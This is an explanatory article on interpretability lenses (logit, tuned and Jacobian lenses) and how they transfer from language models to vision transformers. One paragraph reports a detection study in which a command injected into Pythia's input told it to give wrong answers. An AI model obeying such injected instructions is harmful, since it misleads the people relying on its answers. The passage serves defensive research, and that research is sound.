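# The logit lens in vision transformers: what transfers from language models and what breaks

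## How text and image transformers produce an output

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, passes its input through a stack of layers. A matrix then turns the final layer's result into scores, called logits, one for each word or image class the model can output. The logit lens is a method for looking inside the model by applying this matrix to a middle layer's result and ranking the words or classes by the resulting scores. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it for language models in 2020. Researchers have since applied it to vision transformers, which classify images, and to the image inputs of models that handle both pictures and text.

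Applying the output matrix to an intermediate state is appealing because it produces a ranked list of words, which people can read, unlike a vector of several hundred numbers. It is harder to say what the list reveals about the model's computation, because the model never computes these middle-layer scores in normal operation, and training doesn't directly push the middle layers to suit that matrix.

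### One word through a language model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token selects one row of the embedding matrix, a learned table that holds a vector of $d$ numbers for every item in the vocabulary. The last token in the prompt, "in", selects the same row in every sentence.

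Everything after that happens by addition. The *residual stream* is the running vector that the model keeps for each token, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the plain sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For a model of $L$ blocks, each made of one attention layer and one MLP layer, the final state of a token is

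$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{l} + m^{l}\right)$$

where $x^{0}$ is the embedding, and $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are what the attention layer and the MLP layer of block $l$ add. (Many papers say "layer" where they mean a whole block.)

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. A head computes weights over the tokens it can attend to, takes the weighted sum of their transformed vectors and adds the result to the current token's stream. In a language model, a causal mask limits each head to the current token and earlier ones, so the stream at "in" can receive information from "Eiffel" and "Tower", but not the reverse. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back to the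 stream.

Before each of these layers comes *layer normalisation*, which puts the vector on a standard scale. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each entry. The layer receives a normalised copy, so the values in the stream don't change. After the last block, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary item. The product with each column is that item's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and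 "Paris" should get the highest probability. The vector that began as the entry for "in" now predicts the word after "in". The model makes a prediction like this at every position in the prompt, but a chat user sees only the last one.

Because multiplication by $W_U$ is linear, the sum splits:

$$x^{L}W_U = x^{0}W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^{l}W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{l}W_U$$

Each layer adds its own contribution to every logit, as does each head within an attention layer. The final normalisation complicates this slightly because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. The usual fix, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant, which makes normalisation a linear map plus a shift.

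A middle state is thus a partial sum of the final one, with the same number of entries, so it can be multiplied by $W_U$. This is the simplest argument for the logit lens. But Elhage and colleagues also found that the embedding and unembedding matrices interact mostly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to later layers. Information in those free dimensions hardly affects the logits until a later layer transfers it. They also found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that these neurons may erase information by subtracting what they detect. If that is right, a middle state can contain information that $W_U$ does not show, as well as information that later layers will remove.

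### One image through a vision transformer

The vision transformer (ViT) keeps nearly all of this architecture. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and fed them to a standard transformer as if they were words. The running example is their model ViT-B/32. The "B" stands for Base, meaning 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers, and 32 is the side length of each patch in pixels. A 224×224-pixel image yields $224^2/32^2 = 49$ patches, in seven rows of seven.

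Each patch holds $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ colour values, which a single learned linear projection maps to a *patch token* of 768 numbers. The model can't look patches up in a table because there is no finite list of possible patches. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence, because attention alone doesn't take order into account. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the effect of position embeddings on ViT-B/16, the variant with smaller patches, by fitting a simple classifier to its outputs from five labelled images per class. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, was 64.2% with position embeddings and 61.4% without them, so the model can classify many images without information about patch order.

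The model puts one extra vector, the *class token* (CLS), in front of the 49 patch tokens, making a sequence of 50. Its starting value is learned and identical for every image, so any information it later holds about the image comes through attention.

The 50 vectors then pass through 12 blocks, which make 24 additions to each residual stream. Attention is unmasked, which is a large difference from a language model. Each head computes a full 50-by-50 table of weights, so from the first block onwards any patch can draw on any other, earlier or later in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. A patch token therefore stops being a record of just its own square very early. It keeps that square's place in the sequence, but the information it holds may come from the opposite corner of the image.

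The model normalises the final state of the class token and multiplies it by the *class head*, a matrix with one row per class (1,000 for ImageNet). Softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer in pre-training, but replaced it in fine-tuning with a single matrix, which is what a logit lens needs. The model discards the final states of the 49 patch tokens, so patches affect the output only through the information the class token takes from them in the attention layers. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) point out in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* that during training, only the class token from the last block passes through the class head. Whether the head produces meaningful logits for any other vector therefore has to be tested.

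### Averaging the patches instead

Some vision transformers have no class token. In the alternative design, *global average pooling* (GAP), the class head receives the average of the final patch tokens. Writing $E$ for the class head and $x_i$ for the final state of patch $i$, and leaving normalisation aside,

$$E\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}x_i\right)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}E\,x_i$$

so the model's logits are the average of the logits that the head would give to each patch separately. Applying the class head to one final patch token of a GAP model recovers that patch's actual share of the output. The same operation on a class-token model produces numbers that play no part in the output.

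The choice between a class token and GAP has little effect on accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got very poor results from their first attempt at GAP, but traced them entirely to the learning rate. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports similar performance for both designs and drops the class token to save memory. The chips in use padded sequences to a multiple of 128, so adding one token to 256 patches could increase memory use by up to 50%. In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (2022), GAP was somewhat more accurate, with 76.5% against 75.0% after 90 passes through the training data and 80.0% against 78.2% after 300. Both designs have stayed in use. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT among the models with a class token, and Swin Transformer and CPVT among those with GAP.

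The difference is larger inside the model. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used *linear probes* to compared two versions of ViT-B/32, one trained with a class token and one with GAP. A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a model's intermediate states to predict a label, here the image's class. Probes on individual tokens did very poorly in the class-token version. In the GAP version, they were weak in the early layers and much better towards the output, roughly as in a ResNet, an older convolutional network that also averages at the end. At least as measured by probes, the two designs leave class information in different places.

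### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training moves an image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from the vectors of other captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of candidate descriptions, instead of using a class head.

A vision-language model feeds the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's, into a language model. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic recipe, in which a learned projection maps each image vector to the size of the language model's embeddings, and the resulting *visual tokens* precede the text in the sequence. The training loss covers only the words of the caption, so a visual token never has a correct next word of its own.

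### Decodable and used

A letter's envelope carries an address and a postmark showing when the letter was posted. Both pieces of information are *decodable* from the envelope, meaning that some readout can recover them. Delivery *uses* only the address, because only a change to the address changes where the letter goes.

A successful linear probe shows only that information can be decoded from a network, and Vilas and colleagues warn that probes need not find the features the classifier itself relies on. The logit lens requires no new training. Krojer and colleagues call it an unsupervised version of linear probing, in which the model's own output matrix replaces the trained weights. This rules out the possibility that the probe learned the task from the labels, but the logit lens still only observes the model's internal states. According to Lincroft and colleagues, observing a state shows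 what the model represents, but only intervening on it shows what the model uses.

In *ablation*, a researcher removes a component's output and measures how the prediction changes. The output can be replaced with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. Ferrando and colleagues note that zeros may push the model into states it never reaches in ordinary operation, in which case the damage is weak evidence about the component's normal role. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, so an undamaged prediction does not prove that the component had no role.

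*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some internal states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input. Other names for the method include "resample ablation" and "causal tracing". Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Without patching, the model completes the second prompt with "Rome". When they save the state at "Tower" in layer 20 of the first run and insert it at the same layer of the second, the model completes it with "Paris" instead. The logit lens ranks "France" first for that same state and "Paris" third. Because the patch moved the entire vector, the experiment shows that something in the vector carries the difference between the two cities, but not whether it is the part that the lens displays.

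Patching also transfers easily to image models. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph patched the class token's entry in one attention head of a ViT (head 4 of layer 11), which changed the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie.

A readout is *faithful* if its content matches what later layers use to produce the output. Lincroft and colleagues mention two ways the logit lens can be unfaithful. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information the output depends on may never appear among the top-ranked words.

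## Reading a language model's middle layers with its output matrix

### The experiment on GPT-2

In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The version in most of the examples has 48 blocks, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2's unembedding matrix is its embedding matrix transposed, so applying it to the first state roughly returns the input token. nostalgebraist wanted to see whether the states between the first state and the final prediction would also produce sensible words.

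The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. One plot showed the top-ranked token at every position for every second layer. The top tokens in early layers were usually wrong but often sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was first "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") and later "oregressive", which is correct. After "model with 175", it was first "million" and later a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion".

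Another plot showed the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model finally put first. This measures how close a middle state is to the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. By the middle layers, the final choice usually ranked near the top. nostalgebraist also compared whole distributions, using the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

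which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. The divergence between the final distribution and each layer's readout fell abruptly after the first layer and then declined smoothly. The typical order was nonsense in the very early layers, then words of the right part of speech or register, then better guesses at the next word, though some examples lacked one of these stages.

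The abrupt fall surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual change in the middle. Instead, the readouts almost never looked like the input. Two commenters suggested measuring the KL divergence in the other direction, because it isn't symmetric. Measured against the input, the jump was much smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

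Another example used a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. Just before the second "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the word, but the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word kept a strikingly high rank through the layers, so later positions may have copied it from there. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" were less well preserved in the other text, although they also looked like good candidates.

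nostalgebraist warned that the lens extracts only some of the information in the states and that logits over tokens probably can't express the rest.

### Setting the later updates to zero

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the method from the structure of the residual stream. Let $x^{l}$ be a token's state after block $l$, and let $u^{k}=a^{k}+m^{k}$ be everything that block $k$ adds to it. The model's output logits are then

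$$\mathrm{logits}=\mathrm{LN}\left[x^{l}+\sum_{k=l+1}^{L}u^{k}\right]W_U$$

for any choice of $l$. The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{l})=\mathrm{LN}\left[x^{l}\right]W_U$$

The later updates include any information that attention brings in from other tokens. This may be why "plasma" was missing from the readout. If a late attention layer copies the word from its first occurrence, the lens omits the update that contains it. The formula also assumes that the updates are only added together before the final normalisation, so it suits models that normalise the input to each layer, as most current ones do, better than models that normalise the stream itself after each addition.

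The formula doesn't guarantee a sensible result, but nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 gives one. First, every layer adds to its input, so leaving the vector unchanged is easy to learn, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout the model. Second, training uses weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, if a change of size 1 made by a single layer adds a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, spreading it over ten layers that each make a change of 0.1 reduces the total penalty to $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$.

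A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector. A rotation loses no information, and later layers can take it into account, so the output would be identical. But $W_U$ would produce nonsense from the middle states. A state can therefore contain the answer even when the readout is bad, as Kongmanee (2025) also notes in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, a small study of GPT-2.

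Belrose and colleagues found evidence for the many-small-steps account in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. They compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which prediction error rises fastest. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly away from the gradient in 95% or more of cases. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but they were far larger than random vectors would give in a space of that many dimensions. They also deleted the model's 32 layers one at a time. The first was crucial, but removing any other barely affected the model's predictions. This result only weakly supports the logit lens, which deletes all the later layers at once.

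### Models on which the lens fails

By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI. A modified version, which keeps the last layer and zeroes only the updates before it, helped somewhat but still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B. Belrose and colleagues found similar problems with BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta.

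In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the *input* token. At the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, that token would be "in". GPT-2 had shown almost the opposite pattern. The same operation can therefore return a guess at the next word in one model and a copy of the current word in another, and the list of tokens doesn't show which it is.

Even a plausible readout can be biased, meaning that the lens systematically gives some vocabulary items more probability than the model does. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each item's probability over a large body of text, both for the lens and for the model's final output, and taking the KL divergence of the lens averages from the model averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers. At 4 bits, the lens's average probability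 for the tokens the model produces is a sixteenth of the model's average (as a geometric mean), and at 5 bits it is a thirty-second. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of about 75, are only 0.0068 bits apart on this measure.

Part of the apparent change from "million" to a comma comes from the lens's bias, not from the model revising its belief in light of new evidence. If the readouts were a rational agent's successive beliefs, an observer couldn't predict which way they would move, because the agent would already have made any predictable change. But someone who knows the lens's bias can predict that the tokens it underrates will rise in later layers.

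Belrose and colleagues traced the failures partly to *rogue dimensions*, a few entries in the residual stream that vary far more than the rest and appear in only some layers. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4. Layer normalisation divides the vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so one huge entry shrinks all the others. Earlier research found that removing such a dimension can badly damage a model's performance, so a lens may predict poorly because a rogue dimension is present or absent, regardless of the state's other content.

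The remaining dimensions change too. For each layer of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together across many tokens. With the two rogue dimensions removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the number of layers between them increased. This change is called *representational drift*, and it means that the same information may lie along different directions at different depths. The imaginary rotating model is an extreme case. The covariance matrix often changes sharply at the final layer, the only one whose states $W_U$ receives in training.

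### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the lens in two steps. The first deals with the choice of zero. If the later layers add something other than zero on average, the final state always includes that average, and a readout without it gives the unembedding matrix an unfamiliar kind of vector. They therefore added a constant vector $b^{l}$, learned separately for each layer. To deal with drift, they also multiplied the state by a learned square matrix $A^{l}$, which maps the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the final layer. Together, these make the *tuned lens*:

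$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x^{l})=\mathrm{LN}\left[x^{l}A^{l}+b^{l}\right]W_U$$

The pair $(A^{l}, b^{l})$ is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift, and Belrose and colleagues call it a *translator*. Training starts with $A^{l}$ as the identity matrix and $b^{l}$ as zero, which is the logit lens. It then adjusts $A^{l}$ and $b^{l}$ to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at layer $l$, while the language model stays frozen. This takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators trains in less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

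The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, including its mistakes. Suppose the model will answer "Rome" where the correct word is "Paris", but its middle state contains enough information to work out "Paris". The tuned lens lowers its loss by predicting "Rome", whereas a probe trained on true labels lowers its loss by learning to extract "Paris", so the probe may reveal knowledge that the model never applies. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's output as the target because it doesn't reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned.

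Keeping the original $W_U$ also saves parameters. A new output matrix for each layer would need one row of weights per vocabulary item, from about 50,000 in GPT-2 to over 250,000 in BLOOM, whereas the translator's matrix needs only one row per dimension of the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new output matrices, which needed considerably more training than the translators and often gave worse predictions.

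The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters. A translator trained for one layer also worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers whose covariance matrices differed more (its rank correlation with their similarity was −0.78), which supports the drift explanation. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as translators trained on Vicuna directly.

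Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the readouts could detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an injected command to give a wrong answer, and looked for unusual sequences of readouts. Detection with the tuned lens was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. But a standard outlier test on the raw states of one middle layer matched the tuned lens on those five and beat it on two others, so translating the states into words made them readable to people but did not improve detection.

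### Whether the model depends on the same directions

A lens could predict the output well by relying on features of the middle state that the later layers ignore. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed *causal basis extraction*, which looks for the directions in the residual stream that matter most to the lens. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as

$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(r(x,v))\big)\right]$$

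Here $r(x,v)$ is the state with its component along $v$ replaced by that component's average over a dataset, which removes the information in that direction about this particular input. The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Using the average is safer than setting the component to zero, because the model may rely on the component's usual value as a constant.

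The next step is to erase the same directions in the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, so the lens relied on directions the model also uses. Every direction had at least a small effect on the model's output, including those that hardly affected the lens.

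The lens and the model can depend on the same direction in different ways. If a change to the state doubles the lens's probability for "dog", the model's probability should rise as well. Belrose and colleagues call this *stimulus-response alignment* and tested it on Pythia 160M. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another input, a form of activation patching confined to part of the vector. The *stimulus* is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the *response* is the change in the model's. They measured whether the two changes point in the same direction using cosine similarity, weighted so that rare tokens count less.

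Alignment was higher in later layers, where fewer layers remain to alter the effect. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The models were small, and the scores are averages over many tokens. The scores support the claim that the lens generally depends on causally relevant directions, but they can't show that a particular word in a readout contributed to the output.

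### Readouts of larger and newer models

Researchers still use the plain logit lens, and have extended it to MLP weights and to the visual tokens of vision-language models. In a workshop Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending in "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". The participant suspected a gender stereotype but was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from the result.

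Trained lenses have been slower to reach large models because the number of parameters in each full translator is roughly the square of the residual stream's width. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) reduced this number by restricting the learned part of $A^{l}$ to a product of two thin matrices. In GPT-2 Small, this used about a sixth of the parameters, and the average divergence from the model's output rose only from 0.543 to 0.600. They then trained 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. Intervening where a behaviour was most visible did not always change it the most.

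*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a sharper separation between reading a state and controlling the output. Nadaf computed *function vectors* by subtracting a model's average state without examples from its average state after 15 worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models (versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). The lens counted as successful if the right token reached its top ten in more than 10% of examples at the best layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although the lens failed, while the lens worked although the vector failed in only three.

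Some of the most effective vectors produced incoherent lists of tokens when Nadaf multiplied them by the unembedding matrix. This makes sense if a function vector encodes an instruction for later layers to find the antonym, rather than the antonym itself. Drift might also explain the gap, so Nadaf trained a simplified tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. This lens could only rescale and shift each entry separately, so it couldn't undo a rotation, and whether a full translator would do better remains open. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so the information was present in those cases, but in a form that no lens of this family can display. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

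### Reading intermediate steps with the Jacobian lens

One weakness of the tuned lens is that a translator trained to predict the model's output can sometimes do so without showing how the model reaches it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, demonstrate this on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments in the layers below 58%.

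Their alternative, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, replaces the trained translator with a measurement of the model. Imagine nudging one entry of a middle state very slightly and recording how every entry of the final state moves, at the same token and at all later ones. Repeating this for each entry gives a table of derivatives, the Jacobian. It depends on the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

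$$J^{l}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t',j}}{\partial x^{l}_{t,i}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{JLens}(x^{l})=\mathrm{LN}\left[x^{l}J^{l}\right]W_U$$

Here $t$ is the position of the middle state, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $i$ and $j$ index the entries of the two vectors. If $J^{l}$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens works only if a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. The J-lens estimates where that direction lies at each layer. Its readout therefore ranks the words that a state tends, across many contexts, to make the model say now or later, which may not include the next word.

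On the Mars prompt, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts in which they knew the intermediate concept in advance and it appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two sets and substantially on four, and the tuned lens came last. However, the tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth, and the J-lens predicted it less well than the logit lens through most of the model. The prompts suit a method designed to find intermediate steps, so the result doesn't show that the tuned lens is worse at the task Belrose and colleagues trained it for.

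Gurnee and colleagues also found that removing the translator's constant $b^{l}$ made the tuned lens almost identical to the logit lens in roughly the first third of the model. The tuned lens's better predictions in those layers came from a vector that is the same for every input, so the improvement is not evidence of what a particular state contains.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the directions the J-lens finds by changing the model's state along them. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the state's component along the "spider" direction with its component along "ant", the answer became "6". On 50 two-step factual prompts, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time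 in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, regards the logit lens and tuned lens as largely not useful for such interventions. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts that need several steps of inference, removing a direction found by either older lens changed the output about half as much as removing the matching J-lens direction.

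*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports supporting evidence from 19 non-Anthropic language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens direction halfway through the model made that word the top candidate for 92% to 100% of words. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth but almost 99% at a later layer.

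A single average matrix may still fit some contexts badly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* addresses this by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately for each. Readouts are also limited to ranking single tokens, so "prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", with nothing to show that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues found that about as many J-lens directions as were active at once, typically around 25, explained no more than 10% of the variation in the states beyond what random directions would explain. J-lens readouts in the first third of the model were mostly noise, and the researchers could not determine whether those layers lack content that words could express or hold it in a form the lens does not recover.

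## What changes when the output matrix lists image classes

To apply the logit lens to an image classifier, a researcher replaces the unembedding matrix with the class head. Vilas and colleagues write the readout as

$$p_i^{b}=E\,x_i^{b}$$

Here $x_i^{b}$ is the state of token $i$ after block $b$, and $E$ is the class head. The token can be the class token or any patch. In ViT-B/32 with an ImageNet head, each state of 768 numbers produces 1,000 logits. (The language-model formulas put the vector before the matrix and this one puts it after, which is only a difference in notation.)

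Each logit is the dot product of the state with one row of $E$. Vilas and colleagues call the rows *class prototypes* because they assume that each row encodes the pattern that counts as evidence for its class. If the "goldfinch" row has the largest dot product with a patch's state, the lens labels that patch "goldfinch".

Suppose a model has two classes, $E$ is the identity matrix and there is no normalisation, so the entries of a state are its logits. The lens assigns a middle state of $(2,1)$ to class 1. If the later layers add $(-2,+1)$, the final state is $(0,2)$ and the model outputs class 2. The lens computed the middle state's logits correctly, but they failed to predict the model's output because the lens leaves out the later layers' updates.

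The later update could have two causes. The later layers may add $(-2,+1)$ for every image, in which case $(2,1)$ always leads to class 2, and a tuned lens would learn $(-2,+1)$ as its constant and give the right answer. Or attention may have brought in evidence from other patches of this image that outweighed the evidence already in the state. The readout is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires many images.

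### Normalisation and bias

The formula omits two operations that a standard vision transformer performs before it produces logits. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*, a widely used implementation, the model applies layer normalisation to the final states, and the head adds a *bias*, a learned number for each class. If $c$ is the vector of biases, the complete readout is

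$$E\,\mathrm{LN}(x)+c=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,E\big(\gamma\odot(x-\mu(x))\big)+E\beta+c$$

where $\mu$, $\sigma$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the mean, standard deviation, scale and shift from the normalisation formula.

For language models, *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the final normalisation to every layer's state before the unembedding matrix, because training fitted that matrix to normalised vectors. The same reasoning holds for a class head. Vilas and colleagues include neither the normalisation nor the bias in their equations. The README for their code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, names the script that projects the states but mentions neither operation. Their published description therefore fits several versions of the readout, which can rank the classes differently.

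Dividing by $\sigma$ alone does not change the ranking, because it divides all of a state's logits by the same positive number, but subtracting the mean can. If class 1 has the row $(1,1)$ and class 2 has the row $(1,0)$, the state $(2,1)$ gives them logits of 3 and 2, so class 1 ranks first. Normalisation turns the state into $(1,-1)$, which gives logits of 0 and 1, so class 2 ranks first. The scale $\gamma$ can also change the ranking, because it multiplies some entries of the state by more than others.

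The remaining part, $E\beta+c$, adds a number to each class's score that is the same for every image, token and block, so leaving it out lowers some classes and raises others everywhere. With $E$ as the identity again, a bias of $(0,1.5)$ turns $(2,1)$ into $(2,2.5)$, and class 2 wins. The same bias turns a longer state, $(20,10)$, into $(20,11.5)$, and class 1 still wins. Normalisation would map both states to $(1,-1)$, giving the bias equal weight in each. A readout that includes the bias but skips the normalisation therefore depends more on the bias when states are short. If the residual stream grows with depth, this will affect the early blocks most.

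Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so it makes no difference to any measure based on ranks.

PyTorch's vision transformer does not normalise the residual stream itself between layers, so applying the final normalisation once is enough. For a chess-playing transformer that does normalise the stream, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) develops a longer correction that accounts for the normalisations a middle-layer state has not yet gone through.

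### Which assumptions carry over

The logit lens depends on several properties of language models that an image classifier may lack.

| Assumption | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer adds its output to one running vector per token | Holds | Holds |
| In training, the output matrix reads the final state of the token in question | Holds at every position | In a class-token model, holds only for the class token; in a GAP model, the head reads the average of the patches |
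| Input and output share a space | Often, because many models use one matrix for both | Never for patches |
| The dictionary can name what the state represents | About 50,000 word pieces in GPT-2 | 1,000 classes in ImageNet |
| A token's state depends on a limited part of the input | The current token and earlier ones | From the first block, potentially the whole image |

The residual stream carries over unchanged, so $E$ can multiply a state from any depth.

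In a language model, the unembedding matrix is trained on final-layer states from every position, so the middle-layer states that the logit lens gives it differ from its training inputs only in depth. In a class-token model, middle-layer patch states differ in both depth and position, because the head is trained only on the final state of the class token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) avoids the difference in position by reading only the class token. It takes the class with the highest logit at each layer and records the first layer where that class is correct.

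Joseph instead treats every patch as if it were the class token and passes it through the head. This makes sense only if similar directions represent the same class in patches and in the class token. This is plausible because the same weights process all 50 tokens. An MLP neuron that adds the "goldfinch" direction to the class token will also add it to any patch whose state activates the neuron.

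But attention can also change how information is encoded while moving it. The class token receives a patch's state only after normalisation and multiplication by the attention head's own matrices. A patch could therefore hold strong evidence for "goldfinch" in directions that don't affect $E$'s output, and the attention head could convert it into directions that do. The lens would miss this evidence in the patch even though the model uses it.

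*Lab Note* (2026), a set of experiments on five vision transformers, shows that models also differ in which tokens the head reads. Google's ViT-B/16 uses the class token alone. A distilled model from Facebook averages the class token with a second special token, which it uses to learn from another network. The classifier for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, reads the class token concatenated with the average of the patches. That classifier's matrix has twice as many columns as a token has entries, so $E\,x$ is undefined for a single token. A researcher first has to split the matrix into one half for the class token and one for the patches.

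The DINOv2 classifier was also added after the model was trained. It was fitted to the model's final states, but the model was never trained to work with it, so there is less reason to expect the model's middle states to line up with the classifier's rows.

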